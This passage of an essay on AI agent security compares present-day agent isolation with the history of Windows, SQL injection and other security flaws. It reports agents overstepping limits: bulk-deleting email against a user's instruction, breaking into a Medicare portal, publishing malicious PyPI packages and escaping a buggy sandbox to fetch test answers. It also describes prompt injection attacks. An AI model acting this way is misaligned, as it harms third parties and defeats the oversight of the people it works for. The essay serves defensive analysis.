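Isolation helps less when an agent misuses access it needs. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. No attacker was involved, and the agent had permission to delete messages. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, so nothing enforced it. A check in ordinary software that blocked deletions until she approved them would have prevented this.

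### Failures in the companies' own tests

The incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 happened while AI companies were training or testing their models, often with the usual safeguards removed.

On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found that the portal's server would run instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known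 case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

A list of permitted websites might not have prevented the breach, because a Medicare statistics portal is an obvious source for research on medical spending. An inner boundary like CaMeL's would not have helped either if, as it seems, nobody had planted instructions for the agent to find. OpenAI could have given the agent stored copies of web pages, much as Codex's web search does, but then the agent couldn't have requested new reports from the portal.

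In September, Anthropic analyzed four incidents in which it had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

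When OpenAI's agents set out to attack Hugging Face in July, a barrier was in place to keep them off the internet, but the software that enforced it had a bug. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing whether its models could find known software flaws. Instead of looking for the flaws, the agents used the bug to reach the internet and tried to get the answers from Hugging Face.

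Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took unauthorized actions on real systems.

| Incident | What limited the agent | Would working isolation have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | Nothing by default | Partly, by protecting whatever the agent didn't need |
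| Cline | Too little, since it could install packages | Yes |
| Deleted inbox | An instruction to the model | No |
| Medicare portal | Too little, since it could use live websites | Only by cutting it off from live websites |
| Anthropic's four tests | A misconfigured test environment | Yes |
| Hugging Face | A barrier with a bug | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Internet access allowed on purpose | Only by changing the test |

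In two of these cases, specialists meant to isolate the agent but made a mistake. A household that has to build its own container is unlikely to do better, which is another reason defaults matter.

### What the incidents changed

The companies responded mainly by tightening their own tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases. It hardened the environments where it trains and tests models, and set new requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised money for the country's cyber defenses.

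Governments also concentrated on the companies, and their responses do not limit what an agent can reach on a family's laptop. Australia set up a task force and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its test environments.

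The Medicare breach lacked some of what made Blaster effective. It hurt no large customers, and hardly anyone knew about it for months. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and test runs and had recorded the incident by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. It emailed the Australian agency on September 10, and the agency didn't notice the message for about 36 hours. If a company with a security team can take almost eight weeks to find out what its agent did, a home user may never find out.

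Developers can also respond to an incident by changing the model instead of restricting it. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The lower rate is still too high for household use. The simulation may also be a poor guide to real behavior, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

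### What European law will require

The most direct legal pressure on defaults comes from the European Union, through a law on compensation and another on product security.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Windows 95 licenses typically limited home users to a refund, but under the directive a developer can't escape liability through a license or by blaming the criminal who exploited the defect.

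The directive covers some of the harm that agents do to households, but it covers the deletion of files better than the theft of data. Suppose a web page tricks the washing-machine agent into deleting the family's photographs. If the family has no backup, it can claim for the loss. If the agent instead emails the family's accounts to a thief, the family probably can't claim, because the directive doesn't compensate people for a loss of privacy alone or for purely financial losses.

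A family would also have to show that the agent was defective. It could point out that Codex turns its sandbox on by default, but under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The directive also exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. That exemption may cover OpenClaw itself, but it doesn't cover a company that builds OpenClaw into something it sells. Each member country has to write the directive into its own law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline will have to wait.

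As adopted in 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act requires products to come with a secure default configuration, expose as little as possible to attackers, and limit the damage from an attack. These and the other main requirements take effect on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

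The act also requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Read literally, this could keep nearly every agent off the European market, because developers know about prompt injection and can't fully prevent it. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, since the requirements depend on an assessment of each product's risks. But a developer will need to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is easier if the product has a sandbox on by default.

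The act doesn't mention sandboxes, and most manufacturers can assess their own products, so a developer could argue that permission prompts are enough. It covers agents that people install but may not cover an agent that runs entirely on a company's website. Products on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, but this will probably matter little for agents, which change every few weeks.

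The two laws could have more effect together than separately. The directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. From December 2027, an unsafe default could therefore help a family win its case.

### Large customers and insurers

Large customers can already require isolation for the agents their staff use, but a vendor can satisfy them with an administrator setting that changes nothing for other users.

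Buyers can have a wider effect when they set rules for every product they buy. In June 2007 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that new software for ordinary staff had to run without administrator rights. A developer that wanted to sell to the government had to fix its program, and usually sold the same program to everyone else. The rule may partly explain why fewer programs requested administrator rights on Windows Vista by August 2008, although nobody has separated its effect from that of Vista's prompts. A similar rule for agents could require them to do their normal work inside a sandbox.

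Insurers have changed their customers' security before. After losses from ransomware rose around 2020, many refused to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. Some insurers' first response to AI has been to withdraw coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion makes companies more cautious about using agents, but doesn't reward them for isolating those agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead insures agents that pass its tests.

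Insurance will probably reach households last. Few families would buy a policy for an agent, and an insurer can't easily check how a family has set up its agent.

### Standards and operating systems

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, maps his advice on prompt injection to a European standard, ETSI TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. He wants developers to focus on ordinary software that limits what an agent can do, rather than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Developers can ignore such advice for now. The Cyber Resilience Act may give them more reason to follow standards, because a manufacturer that follows an officially recognized one is presumed to comply with the Act.

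Operating system makers could do more than anyone else to shorten the delay, as Google did when it gave every Android app its own account. In October 2026 Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them. Microsoft had launched its containment system for agents in Windows a couple of weeks earlier, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*. A year before Gallot's statement, the company had advised people to turn on Windows 11's agent features only if they understood the security implications.

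Microsoft can set strict defaults for its own agents. Imposing them on other developers' agents would be harder because, at the operating-system level, an agent behaves much like any other program that opens files and contacts websites. A rule broad enough to cover every agent would also cover backup tools and programmers' utilities, so Microsoft would face the same compatibility problem that has kept most Windows programs out of sandboxes.

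### Windows 95 again

Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, an essay from 2025, predicts a wave of attacks. It argues that Windows 95 attracted viruses because it had many users and placed few limits on programs, and that agents are heading for the same combination. At a security conference that summer, researchers showed 14 attacks on assistants that use Google's Gemini model. Some hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and one could turn on a victim's furnace. The author knew of no serious attack by criminals so far. Viruses took 10 to 15 years to become a serious problem for personal computers, and the author expected attacks on agents to become one sooner.

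This forecast has held up well so far, since the Cline attack came within about half a year. But that was a single attack rather than a wave of them, and it affected thousands of computers, far fewer than the millions that Blaster infected.

The essay also argues that agents are in a worse position than Windows 95 was. Engineers in 1995 knew how to build a secure operating system and only had to move people onto it, whereas nobody knows how to make an AI agent secure, even in principle.

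Developers know how to build the outer boundary around an agent, and many have built one, so the claim that they don't know how to isolate agents fits the inner boundary better. The essay acknowledges in a note that researchers had proposed designs, but says that these either restrict the agent severely or merely make attacks harder. CaMeL fits the first description, since it stops nearly all planted instructions but finishes fewer tasks. Windows NT also had serious drawbacks in 1993, and most of them shrank as memory got cheaper and developers wrote new programs. CaMeL's drawbacks might shrink too if models get better at planning, but there is much less evidence for that than there was for falling memory prices.

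A manager of Google's security products, quoted in the essay, was more hopeful. He called real attacks "exceedingly rare" in 2025 and expected several layers of defense to reduce the problem until ordinary users seldom worried about it. Under this forecast, agents would never get a complete fix but would be protected the way antivirus programs protected Windows 95, though perhaps more effectively. According to the essay, developers do now detect and answer attacks much faster than they did in 1995, but attackers can also produce new variants faster.

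Jamieson O'Reilly thinks that the economics of agents make wide adoption inevitable, whatever the security tradeoffs. That is what happened with Windows 95.

### DOS at high speed

Vonng's *Agent OS* compares agents to MS-DOS programs. Vonng writes that personal computers took 30 years to get from MS-DOS to modern operating systems, and that agents are "speedrunning that history". He expects the comparison to predict the most important technical directions for two or three years, which would mean until about 2028.

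Most of Vonng's predictions concern how agents will store and retrieve information. Vonng is more cautious about security, comparing prompt injection to the buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that Blaster exploited, and noting that processors took decades to get defenses against buffer overflows. Vonng calls sandboxes necessary but far from sufficient, because a sandboxed agent can spend a week making bad decisions without setting off an alarm. Vonng therefore expects tools that record what an agent did and why to become a separate industry in 2026 or 2027. Vonng had recently built such a tool and also develops database software, so the forecast favors the kinds of products Vonng makes.

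The evidence that agents will be isolated sooner is mixed. Companies have built sandboxes for agents quickly. Microsoft released Execution Containers less than a year after OpenClaw appeared, while the first Windows with protected memory came eight years after the 80386. But how fast companies build a mechanism is weak evidence of when they will turn it on for everyone. Home users waited another eight years for Windows NT's protection.

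### How far known techniques would go

Pirch and colleagues are the most optimistic about what developers could do now. They argue that some things people want from agents are insecure by design, but that developers could fix many flaws with established operating-system techniques. They also think that combining protections already present in different agents would improve security without new research.

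Their results allow a rough check. They tried 16 attacks on four agents. Ten of the attacks failed against at least one agent. No agent stopped the other six, which included reading another user's conversations, tampering with the agent's memory and sending unauthorized messages. Combining the agents' existing protections would therefore have raised OpenClaw's score from zero to 10 out of 16, if they work as well together as they do separately. Some of the agents may also have resisted only because they had fewer features to attack.

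The researchers also argue that a system should be reasonably secure by default. Many users could make their agents safer by changing the settings, but doing so correctly takes expert knowledge.

### Why prompt injection may not follow the old pattern

David C gives the best reason to doubt that old fixes predict new ones. Many security professionals compare prompt injection to SQL injection, the attack on databases through website forms. He calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection will get a similar fix.

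SQL injection followed a pattern similar to that of home computers. People first described it in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when many important websites depended on databases and few had protected them. After a decade of break-ins, developers adopted better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. But that fix relied on separating commands from data, which a language model can't reliably do.

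David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he thinks they can only reduce how often attackers trick a language model and how much harm follows, and that people shouldn't use one where the remaining risk is too high.

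The objection is to expecting a cure for prompt injection. He still warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build AI into most applications without planning for such attacks. The objection also strengthens the case for limiting what a model can reach when an injection succeeds.

His argument is weaker against designs like CaMeL, which he cites approvingly, because they don't rely on the model to make the separation. Whether they count as a fix depends on how many useful tasks agents built this way can eventually do.

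### The delay so far

The three measures of the delay for home computers apply loosely to agents. The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. CaMeL, published in March 2025, showed that an inner boundary could work with existing models. Codex had a sandbox on by default by June 2026 at the latest. Like Windows NT, it was mainly for people at work.

| Clock starts | Delay for home computers | Starting point for agents | Time passed by December 2026 | If agents took as long |
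|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism known, or problem named | 39 years | September 2022 | 4.2 years | 2061 |
| Means available on ordinary machines | 16 years | March 2025 | 1.7 years | 2041 |
| On by default in one product | 8 years | June 2026 | 0.5 years | 2034 |

The dates in the last column are not forecasts, but the 27 years between them show how much the answer depends on the starting point. The first row is generous to agents' developers on the outer boundary, where the remedy was decades old before anyone built an agent. It is unfair to them on the inner boundary, because no remedy was known when the problem was named, and CaMeL came two and a half years later.

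The short time so far also doesn't show that agents are moving faster than home computers did. In the autumn of 1997, 4.2 years after Microsoft released Windows NT, households were still buying Windows 95. Someone who looked only at new home PCs would have seen no sign that Microsoft would isolate the programs on them within about four years.

Adding more of the available cases would not help, because they are not independent. Nearly all come from Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose engineers learned from one another. These are also the cases people wrote about, usually because the delay was notorious or the solution succeeded. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on which one is used for comparison. Android apps were isolated from the first day, Firefox took about eight years, and most Windows programs still aren't isolated.
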